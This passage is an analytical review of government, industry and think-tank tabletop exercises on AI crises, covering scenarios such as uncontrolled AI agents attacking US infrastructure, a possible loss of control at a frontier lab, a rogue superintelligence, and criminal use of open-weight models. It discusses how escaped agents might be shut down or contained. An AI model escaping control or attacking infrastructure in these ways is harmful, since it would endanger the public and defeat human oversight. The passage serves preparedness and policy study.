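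Different organisers ran the two series with different players and attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A firmer test would give similar groups the same attack, with a foreign government behind it in half the runs and an uncontrolled AI in the other half.

### What players could not do about the agents

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, but found that they still lacked most of what they needed.

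Players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down the machines at risk. Nobody knew which robots and control systems were in use in the United States, or where. Many of the robots might come from abroad, so the government would need the cooperation of both foreign and American manufacturers. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches inside the machines, since a compromised robot may ignore an order sent over the network. Manufacturers would have to fit these switches to a great many products years before a crisis. The two groups that discussed the idea during backcasting raised concerns about security and civil rights. If the government could use the switches to stop every delivery robot in a city, an attacker could try to do the same.

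Players also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, but they did not know which systems those were. They relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is a poor guide because an official cannot disconnect a whole sector and the list doesn't show which hospital or pumping station is most exposed. In the second turn, all four groups expected that much of the country's infrastructure might be hard to restore, and they asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

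All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. A pulse would probably destroy much of the equipment the players were trying to protect, so the suggestion mainly shows how few options they had in between. Some players proposed writing rules of engagement in advance for this kind of opponent.

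Talking to the agents was no easier. Players said they would first need to better understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology. The agents follow a script and never reply, so the groups could not find out whether that understanding would have helped.

Communication among humans was a problem too. Every group recommended responses that relied on close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before such an emergency, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. This seems one of the more practical requests, since two governments can set up a channel without agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is.

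Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and players in both disagreed. Some favoured a form of civil defence in which people might destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others thought this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the damage worse. The players agreed that the government would need a clear message, but they didn't settle what it should be. The disagreement over destroying machines is a more useful finding than this agreement, which gives a communications office little to act on.

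In every run, at least some players argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep AI research and development going during the emergency. This is hard to reconcile with the wish to isolate data centres. Defensive AI needs data centres too, so a government that disconnects them to contain the agents may disable its own best defence. A crisis playbook would have to specify which facilities stay on, who decides, and how to verify that the agents have not reached them.

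Many players thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues report this as a reason to build defences and write plans before a crisis. It is a good reason if real agents would spread as far and as fast as those in the scenario, but RAND decided how far the scenario's agents had spread in a week. The researchers emphasised loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how the risk would appear. The players' pessimism is therefore a judgement about the situation they were given, and is little evidence of how likely that situation is.

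### A possible loss of control inside a laboratory

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation set at an earlier and less certain stage than Robot Insurgency, which begins after the agents have escaped. The institute, an American think tank, ran the simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium on emerging technologies at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, a company building the most capable models of the time. Later information added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had reached AGI.

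The roles included the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and foreign actors such as China, so a player could respond on China's behalf, which RAND's format doesn't allow. The scenario was also closer to the problem officials would probably face first, a worrying report from inside a company that might be a false alarm. If it were false, a government that seized the company's systems could do serious harm for no benefit. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, people are already dead and nobody disputes that there is an emergency.

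The players struggled with how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the problem, what response would be proportionate, and where the legal and ethical limits lay. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. He was more pessimistic than the RAND players, who came away with a list of playbooks to write. The two views are compatible if officials prepare things that many crises would require, such as a contact at each company or a procedure for isolating a data centre, rather than a complete plan for each one.

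The institute concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. A single simulation can't support a much stronger claim. The participants had also just heard the institute's research on AI risks, including malicious use and system failures, which may have shaped what they looked for. Still, players in an exercise run by a different organisation, in a different format, wanted to verify the facts before anything else.

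### Is the breakthrough real?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which no attack has taken place. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

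Players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's threshold showed what the company claimed. Both claims were hard to check from Washington, and a company that asks for government support has a reason to describe its product as AGI. Players wanted the government to be able to track frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies before one of them made a claim like this.

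The players also debated what was holding the companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. If the claim proved false, unneeded power stations would still produce electricity, but the government could not easily take back classified data it had shared.

The players' deeper disagreement was over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and how it could use that advantage. Those who expected a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but could make US-China relations less stable in a crisis. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's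 progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

Players' recommendations depended partly on what they meant by AGI, because the definition affected how long they thought the government had to act. Someone who takes the term to mean a system that can rapidly improve itself might think the outcome would be decided within a few weeks. If the term instead means a model that does most office work as well as a person, a player might expect a major economic event with time for hearings and legislation. In a real crisis, the committee could save time by discussing what the company's system can do without using the term AGI.

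The six runs showed that the policy disagreement depends on whether people believe AGI would bring a lasting advantage. A discussion cannot settle that question, but officials who understand its importance can ask for analysis of it before they have to decide whether to respond to a Chinese programme.

### A virus escapes

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise whose players were drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The committee has to deal with both the spreading disease and the possibility that somebody will release another virus on purpose.

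Players' recommendations again depended on a technical judgement, in this case whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. The answer affects whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, which also divided players. If AI mainly speeds up work that a few expert teams could already do, intelligence agencies can watch those teams. If it gives the same ability to many people who previously had no chance of making a pathogen, there are too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. Players also discussed how restrictions would hinder legitimate research and business, and debated what kind of act should trigger retaliation and how to deter such an act.

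The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, ahead of any measure involving AI models. These systems detect unusual outbreaks and would be just as useful against a natural virus or a laboratory accident that didn't involve AI. This makes them the most convincing no-regret measure in the series, because a government can justify the cost even if it thinks the scenario is far-fetched. Players also asked for more monitoring of who was acquiring the relevant capabilities, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

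The scenario was about AI, but a little surprisingly, it led to a request that public health officials could have made without it. The players may have found the measure that does the most good whatever AI adds to the risk. Or, because the pandemic in the scenario had already begun, detecting the next outbreak may have seemed more urgent than preventing somebody from designing it. A group presented with the same AI model a month before the accident might have made restricting it the first priority.

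### Jobs, companies and public trust

The remaining two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, move away from military threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 26 runs between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every run, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and that the job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. Players looked for ways to get through a period in which economic stability, institutional legitimacy and technical control of AI might all fail.

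Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has. A warning from nearly every run is good evidence that the concern is widespread among the people RAND invited, but much weaker evidence about the labour market. Whether unemployment insurance can cope depends on how many people lose their jobs and how fast, and estimating that takes an economic model and employment data. The exercises are better suited to exploring what officials, employers and charities would each expect the others to do once the job losses began.

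RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) also examines what organisations outside government could do, drawing on published research, interviews with people in business and civil society, and five RAND tabletop exercises. It suggests that the most advanced developers, cloud providers and users in high-risk fields set up separate teams for AI risk, formal routes for reporting problems upwards, and written safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use). A smaller firm could start by making one executive responsible, listing the AI systems it uses and making sure a person can override the important ones. Large buyers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, while employers and unions could prepare to retrain workers.

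These proposals do not rest on the five exercises alone, which makes them better supported but also makes it hard to tell what the exercises contributed. They address part of a problem in Robot Insurgency, where players wanted companies to shut down infected machines but did not know how to arrange it. A company with a list of its AI systems, a responsible executive and a tested way to override those systems would at least be able to act when the government asked.

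### What recurs from one scenario to another

Smith and colleagues planned to look for trends across the scenarios, and Shenk, Girven and colleagues do this for two scenarios about economic and social effects. In all three security scenarios, the players' advice depended on a technical fact that they could not establish during the meeting. In Robot Insurgency they needed to know whose agents had attacked, in Two Moonshots whether a claimed breakthrough was real, and in Viral Uplift how much AI added to what people could already do.

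The players recommended giving the government more capacity to analyse AI, but their agreement isn't decisive. RAND recruited partly from people who work on AI policy, who may be inclined to think that governments need more AI expertise. Players in any crisis exercise also want more information, because the designers deliberately withhold some of it. The CSIS players were just as frustrated by poor information, and analysing AI models would not have helped them.

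The things players wanted to know require different staff and access. Tracing an AI agent to its source requires cooperation from network operators and AI companies. Checking a company's claim to have reached AGI requires testing the model, which the company may not allow without a contract or a legal order. Estimating what a model adds to a biological threat requires biologists, and laboratory work that may take longer than a week. A single "rapid AI analysis" unit set up for all three purposes could therefore have the wrong staff, or no right of access, for a particular crisis.

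## What have cyber agencies, AI companies and emergency services rehearsed?

In a real crisis, people below cabinet level would do most of the work of arranging the shutdowns that Robot Insurgency's players wanted. They would include officials at cyber agencies, security teams at AI companies and local emergency services. Some of these groups have held their own exercises. Most of their scenarios are more modest than RAND's, and the organisers have published far less about what the players said and did.

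### CISA's first exercise

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the defence of American infrastructure against cyberattack. On 13 June 2024 it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, led the four-hour session, which more than 50 AI experts attended at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA named 13 of the companies present, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and several small firms that sell protection for AI systems. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, though CISA said other leading technology firms attended. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Justice, and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies also took part.

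The incident was a cyberattack involving an AI system, a much narrower problem than AI agents acting on their own. CISA kept the details private at first and later published the scenario. The law firm Alston & Bird highlighted three parts of it for clients. Attackers use AI to improve their phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. They also persuade an employee to download a malicious generative AI model into the company's systems. As the attack becomes serious, the company and the government have to decide what to tell each other.

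The malicious model is the part of the exercise that most clearly involves AI. A model file can also contain ordinary computer code, which may run as soon as somebody loads the file, so an employee trying out a new tool could let an intruder in. A security team that found such a file would want to know whether other companies had downloaded it too. No company can find that out alone, which is a good reason for competitors and government agencies to rehearse together.

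CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on its AI exercises, lists four objectives: to explore opportunities for sharing information, to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, to find weaknesses in existing response plans, and to learn what government, industry and international participants each needed from the others. These aims are reasonable for a first look at the problem but too vague for a test.

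Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the collaborative, said the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and the companies learn whom to contact in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks valued the chance to discuss current threats and speculate about new ones.

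The companies' praise in CISA's announcement is less informative. Jonathan Dambrot, chief executive of the AI security firm Cranium, referred to "the insights we will gain from this exercise", although the announcement came out the day after it. Palo Alto Networks also described the benefits in the future tense. Both companies seem to have written their statements before the exercise, so the statements are weak evidence of what anyone learned.

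### Would the companies really share?

An AI security practitioner who blogs as josephtlucas gives a more useful account in *Thoughts*, a short set of notes on CISA's exercise. *Thoughts* praises how CISA ran the session and asks for more like it, but objects that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions and legal powers, so a company may be happy to tell one of them something it would keep from the other. Companies in the same group may be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. The blogger suspected that companies already have channels for sharing but stay silent because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits.

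Alston & Bird pointed to similar worries. A report about an AI incident could reveal which company was affected, how that company uses AI, or that someone had found a new way to attack. The firm thought that keeping reports confidential and limiting who sees each one might be key to getting companies to share.

A tabletop exercise is badly suited to testing whether companies would share information about an attack. Because the attack is invented, a company can describe it openly without giving away secrets, alarming customers or risking a lawsuit. Players can honestly say they would call CISA within the hour, but their lawyers might stop them in a real attack. To make the exercise more realistic, organisers would have to include the companies' lawyers, and could privately give each company a reason to stay quiet, for example that it is about to sign a large contract with another company in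 the room. They could then see who shared what, and how long it took.

The blogger also asked whether AI incidents differ from other cyber incidents. *Thoughts* treats AI as a technique that many fields will use, and its first impression is that existing processes could adapt, even to a faster pace. Participants who spoke to Axios, however, said that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook. The blogger's view is more convincing for an incident like the one in the scenario, because phishing and malicious downloads are old problems and a security team would respond to a poisoned model much as it would to any other infected file, by isolating the machine and looking for copies. The answer would be less clear if the AI system itself were choosing what to attack next, but CISA's first scenario did not include that possibility, at least in the parts Alston & Bird described.

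### The playbook and the second exercise

CISA planned from the start to turn the discussions into a playbook. It drafted one after the first exercise and tested the draft in the second with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators who were building AI into their systems. Bringing in the operators was a clear improvement, because a developer who knows its model has a flaw may not know, as a water plant's operator would, whether switching the model off would also stop the pumps.

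CISA had moved from exploring a problem to testing a draft plan, but outsiders cannot judge how well the test went. CISA's series page has the scenario for the first exercise but not the second. It includes no findings from either exercise and no account of what CISA changed in the draft afterwards.

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 as a guide for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI. CISA describes the information sharing that the playbook supports as voluntary, so a company can keep an incident to itself without breaking any rule in it. Companies may speak more freely to an agency that isn't threatening them with a penalty. But if the blogger is right about incentives, the playbook will mostly help companies that were already willing to share.

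Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone uses the playbook, because companies would normally share information about AI incidents in confidence. CISA could clear this up, without naming any company, by publishing how many AI incidents are reported to it each year and how quickly it passes warnings on.

A few weak signs point to neglect. By March 2025 the press release announcing the playbook carried a notice that archived content may be out of date, but CISA uses that notice across its archive, and it does not mean the agency has withdrawn the playbook. In September 2025, eight months after publishing the playbook, CISA still said on the series page that it "will incorporate" the lessons of the exercises into one. Government web pages are often out of date, so this could mean very little. No third AI exercise in the series seems to have followed.

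### CISA's staff in 2026

CISA's staff losses are a more serious concern. In *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, Greig (2026) reported in August that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the total, had left or lost their jobs since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out how the cuts have affected CISA's work. They complained in their letter that little is known about how the agency has replaced the knowledge it lost.

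The agency is now rebuilding. Nick Andersen, its acting director, planned to hire about 300 people, and by 9 September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Even if all of them start, they will replace only about a quarter of those who left. Andersen is giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. That is sensible because the agency must deal with real attacks every day, but it may leave fewer people to plan exercises. In October CISA also adopted a strategy with a yearlong schedule to review its capabilities, which DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, described as part of the rebuilding.

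The losses matter particularly here because the main benefit Romans described was knowing whom to call, and some of that knowledge goes with people when they leave. Companies reorganise, so some of their contacts will also have changed since 2024. CISA could measure the problem without another four-hour exercise by calling every number on the list one evening and counting how many people answer, know what the call is about and have the authority to act. The yearlong review would be a good time to do this.

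### The Army and attacks at machine speed

The US Army has also held two AI tabletop exercises with industry. About 15 chief executives attended the first, in September 2025. It led to a project to bring AI to field units, budgeting and supply chains, so it was more about adopting AI than handling a crisis.

The second, on 27 April 2026, dealt with AI-driven cyberattacks. Fourteen senior executives spent half a day at the Pentagon with Army leaders and officers from US Cyber Command, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) lists 12 of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The other two asked not to be named. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote the scenario, in which an adversary uses AI to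 attack Army networks continuously during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027. The attacks adapt faster than human defenders can respond.

Participants had to identify existing AI tools that could help the defenders. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product. The Army hoped to start trying out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, a short enough deadline for someone to check whether the exercise led to anything.

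Breaking Defense reported that the Army also considered a "risk continuum" during the discussion. Under such a policy, how closely humans supervise the decisions of defensive AI agents would depend on the circumstances, and commanders might give the agents more freedom in wartime than in peacetime. This could be the right policy, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. The designers made the attacks too fast for people to handle, which left the players few other options, and many of the companies advising the Army sell AI or cyber defences.

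A follow-up exercise could examine the risks of letting a defensive agent act alone. For example, the agent might mistake a surge in wartime supply orders for an attack and disconnect the logistics network. Players would have to decide who can overrule the agent and estimate how long that would take. They might still want it to act alone after considering such a mistake.

### RAND's questions for government

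RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) considers how policymakers should prepare for the same threat, AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. Unlike the Infinite Potential reports, it offers a structured way to make decisions. It recommends that the government continue wargaming scenarios, bring in more AI expertise, make infrastructure more resilient and use AI responsibly in its own defences.

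The study centers on guiding questions about possible government actions in seven areas: work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. This range helps show what the other exercises left out. CISA's sessions concentrated on work with companies, although the FBI and intelligence agencies were present, and the Army's concentrated on military networks. Neither set of sessions appears to have covered, for example, whether the Treasury could freeze the money an attacker was using to rent computing power, or who would decide to try it. An exercise designer could take one question from each area and find out which department believes it is responsible for answering it.

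### Emergency calls

On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that campaigned for stronger AI safety rules, held an exercise for 911 call-takers with Fairfax County, Virginia. It took place at the centre that houses the county's public safety and transport operations. Local public safety agencies, federal officials and national associations took part. The scenarios covered AI that undermines public trust in first responders or interferes with their work, with effects ranging from slower responses to long shutdowns of whole systems.

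Emergency services are important to include because staff in a county operations centre would have to decide which ambulance to send if the emergency telephone system failed. A cabinet-level exercise may cover the same failure in one line of a briefing.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) gives no measured results and does not identify which preparations participants found lacking. Participants watched presentations on how AI was improving, then discussed scenarios based on tools already available. The organisation's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said afterwards that the threat was "outpacing our preparedness". He may have been right, but participants had just heard a forecast of growing danger from a group that wanted the government to do more about it.

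A functional exercise could produce better evidence. Trainers could mix AI-generated voices into practice calls and measure how often call-takers spot them, how often they wrongly dismiss a real caller, and how much longer real callers wait. Wrongly dismissing real callers matters most, because a call-taker who has learned to be suspicious might hang up on somebody whose house is on fire. The original exercise concentrated on threats that AI safety experts expected within six to 12 months. That period ended in January 2026, so the organisers could now compare the scenarios with what emergency services have faced.

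### What the AI companies rehearse on their own

AI companies also hold exercises without the government, but the public knows very little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out what would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

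An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. This description fits a tabletop exercise well, but it leaves out what the scenarios are, who takes part and whether the company has changed anything as a result. Anthropic declined to comment, which is not evidence that it does less than OpenAI.

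The planning Curi describes is mostly about politics. The executives were preparing for public anger at the companies and their leaders, and they assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move quickly to restrict AI. They mainly worked to educate members of Congress. They knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. The companies seem to share RAND's expectation that crises will drive AI policy.

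Rehearsing political fallout is different from rehearsing a response to the attack itself. Suppose criminals use a company's model to disable the water supply in several cities. In an operational exercise, participants would work out who at the company can suspend the attackers' access overnight, what happens to hospitals that rely on the same model, and who sends the attack records to CISA. Success would mean stopping the attack sooner and reducing the harm. In a political exercise, they would decide what the chief executive should tell Congress and which bills the company should support. The company might consider it a success to avoid a law it disliked, even if this did nothing to restore the water sooner.

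A company can have good reasons to prepare for the politics of a disaster. Congress will probably need technical advice quickly, and a badly drafted law could do harm. But political preparation can conflict with preparation for the technical response. Security teams at other companies would want full details of the attack within hours, while a team worried about lawsuits and hearings might want to release as little as possible until it knew who was to blame. A company that rehearses the two separately may not discover this conflict until a real attack.

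A proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, Curi notes, and open-weight models are an obvious gap. A company could at least run a planned shutdown of one of its own models to find out how much of the problem a switch would solve. It could then tell Congress how long the shutdown took, which customers lost service and whether any copies kept running.

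## What did European, Canadian and congressional exercises find?

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed what a government might do if criminals had already downloaded an open-weight model, which a kill switch could not reach. RAND Europe designed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI. In one session per country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers over the two turns of RAND's Day After format. Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026.

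### FlowGPT and its rival

FlowGPT is an invented frontier AI model whose developer has the state's public backing and funding. In the first turn, criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers could press the company to suspend accounts, tighten the model's safeguards or hand over records of who asked for what, and they could threaten its funding if it refused. These measures work only because the criminals need the company's cooperation every time they use the model.

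In the second turn, another developer releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. A criminal can download it and run it on a private or rented computer, with no account to suspend and no company records to inspect. Even if the developer later publishes a safer version, criminals can keep the old one. A successful crackdown on FlowGPT might then do little except move its criminal users to the rival model.

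Players suggested several ways to protect vulnerable systems, including restricting access to the AI model and running mock attacks on the most important networks. Restricting access would achieve very little in the second turn, but mock attacks would still help, because a hospital that finds and fixes a weakness is safer whichever model the attacker uses. Governments could also pursue the criminals or the companies that rent them computing power, although this is slower than asking one developer to close an account.

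Even the first turn was probably easier for ministers than a real crisis would be. Negele and colleagues found that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI value chain, the sequence of industries from chips to finished services. The most capable models come mainly from American companies and the best open-weight ones from China, so a Dutch or German minister might well be calling a foreign developer that has never received money from their government. Many European governments would start a crisis with the same lack of leverage that ministers faced in the second turn.

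### When does a run of cyberattacks become a crisis?

Players in all three countries debated when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, this debate took up time players could have spent on the response.

For example, suppose 30 town halls, a port and two hospitals lose their computer systems in the same week. Each victim has an agency to call, and no single attack would justify a cabinet meeting. Somebody has to assess the attacks together and have the authority to convene the ministers.

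The players wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. A threshold would probably work better if it were based on effects, such as the number of hospitals turning ambulances away, than on proof that the attackers had used AI, which investigators might need weeks to obtain. Because any fixed number will sometimes be wrong, a threshold that required ministers to meet would also be safer than one that required them to take a particular step.

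National agencies also had no systematic review of how vulnerable government networks and essential services were to attackers using AI, so players could not work out early on what to protect first. The American players in Robot Insurgency had the same problem. A government can address this by carrying out such a review, without running another exercise.

### Acting against a national champion

The state had publicly supported FlowGPT's developer, so ministers could not act against the company, a strategic asset, without admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. A real cabinet might include both the minister who announced the investment and one who wanted to shut the model down.

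The exercise probably understates how reluctant ministers would be. The players were officials standing in for politicians, and the company was fictional, so none of them had appeared in public with its chief executive or had its employees as constituents. The problem still took up much of the discussion, which makes the finding more convincing.

Ministers also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks. They depended on a voluntary assessment from the developer, which had an obvious interest in describing the problem as manageable, and they could not check its claims. Players therefore asked for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and a structured flow of information from developers to government.

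Public money could help with the second request. Players saw funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers, for example by making a grant conditional on access to safety tests and records of misuse. The investment would still make a minister reluctant to act, but it would also give the government a right to that information. Officials would have to write the condition before paying the money, and it would not bind a foreign rival. The open-weight rival would be easier to test in one respect, because government experts could download it without anybody's permission.

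The claim that Europe lacks testing capacity has support from outside the exercises. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has argued that Europe has legal authority over AI but no trusted body able to evaluate sensitive frontier models on terms that companies and security agencies would accept. Britain has such a body, the AI Security Institute, which provides this kind of testing and also helped design the exercises. Players in all three countries asked for testing capacity, and they may be right to want it. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario withheld any independent assessment of FlowGPT.

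The players also disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only within a small circle of trusted governments or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing would let more victims protect themselves, but it could also show a hostile government which weaknesses remained unfixed. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis, and the players wanted arrangements that allies could activate quickly.

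They were more specific about messages at home, where they thought practical information for the people most exposed would be more useful than a broad warning or silence. This is a better starting point than the "clear message" Robot Insurgency's players agreed on, because it gives a communications office something to prepare. A hospital's IT manager can follow an instruction to disconnect a particular program tonight, but hardly anyone can act on the news that AI attacks are increasing.

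### Ottawa considers superintelligence

Canadian officials looked several years further ahead. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Ontario, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They received a background paper beforehand and split into groups to discuss possible futures and what these might mean for national security. This was closer to scenario planning than to a crisis tabletop, since the groups were not deciding how to respond to an attack already under way.

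Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), built the futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves by 2030, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Five speeds, two levels of control and three numbers of developers give 30 combinations. The organisers picked five, mostly extreme ones, because they thought governments usually neglect those. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks.

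| Scenario for 2030 | What it assumes | Some of the participants' worries | Some of their requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI barely improves, but its use spreads | Reliance on a few systems; foreign interference through private AI companies | Better coordination between departments; systems that resist AI-enabled attacks |
| Precarious Precipice | AI stops just short of AGI and people can mostly control it | Job losses, unreliable information and the loss of human expertise | Adaptable laws, licences for AI, and incident reports on the aviation model |
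| Hypercompetition | Companies or states control two or more ASIs | Weak oversight of companies; an arms race between states | Antitrust measures, advance agreements on nationalisation, and channels between rivals |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only ASI | Pre-emptive strikes and lasting domination | New international bodies, emergency plans and archives that are not digital |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control an ASI | Human extinction; starvation caused by desperate countermeasures | International agreements to prevent it; backup systems that work without computers |

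The AI Stall group may have had the most useful discussion for officials planning budgets. It concluded that the spread of existing AI would change national security even if the technology stopped improving. A department can therefore justify some preparation, such as finding out which services depend on a single AI supplier, without taking a view on superintelligence.

The most revealing contrast came from Hyperpower, where one discussion assumed that the United States controlled the only ASI and another assumed that China did. The system's assumed capabilities were much the same in both. Participants considering the American version debated the possible benefits, although several thought that a rival might start a nuclear war to prevent American dominance. In the Chinese version, nobody identified any benefit, and some contributors called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".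 The workshop also considered a rogue ASI that might kill everyone, which would be worse, but the remark shows that participants' judgement of the danger depended heavily on who controlled the system.

When someone asked what would happen if Canada's alliance with the United States weakened, some participants suggested hoping to be on good terms with the Americans when they developed ASI. The suggestion is bleak, but it accurately reflects the options of a country without its own frontier developer. In the closing discussion, one participant said the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands, which would be a reason not to rely on either superpower.

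The group discussing rogue ASI had several of the same ideas that RAND's players would have that spring. It considered electromagnetic pulses, citizen defence brigades and trying to find out the AI's motives. The Canadians recognised that a worldwide pulse would cause mass starvation and the loss of much human knowledge, and they put most weight on preventing such a system through international agreement. The fact that two separate groups considered electromagnetic pulses is some evidence that officials have few ideas for stopping an AI that has already spread, though both groups may have got the idea from the same few films and published scenarios.

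At the end of the Canadian exercise, participants called for a government office for advanced AI and legal protection for whistleblowers. Some wanted to designate certain AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that the laboratories could share information relevant to national security. Others wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed responses when a system passed a set level. This resembles the European request for thresholds, which would trigger a response to attacks already under way. The Canadian threshold would depend on what a model can do, so it could trigger a response before the model has harmed anyone, and a government could use both kinds.

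Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing now for the full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. They argue that even a five percent chance of such systems in that time would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a good argument for having a plan, but not for any particular plan or level of spending. Workshop participants also raised the much more drastic option of preventing anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter in one, and suggest that governments may need to pursue both kinds at once. Some of the bets conflict, such as speeding up the adoption of AI by removing regulatory obstacles and agreeing on international limits to its adoption if too many decisions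 pass to machines.

The workshop can't be used to estimate how likely superintelligence is, because the organisers assumed it in most of the scenarios. Canada's Network for Strategic Analysis says the exercise "concluded governments must prepare now" for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The organisers did conclude that, but they relied on published forecasts and the size of the stakes as well as on the discussion. More distinctively, the participants showed which of these futures Canadian officials find frightening and how little they think Canada could do alone.

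### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

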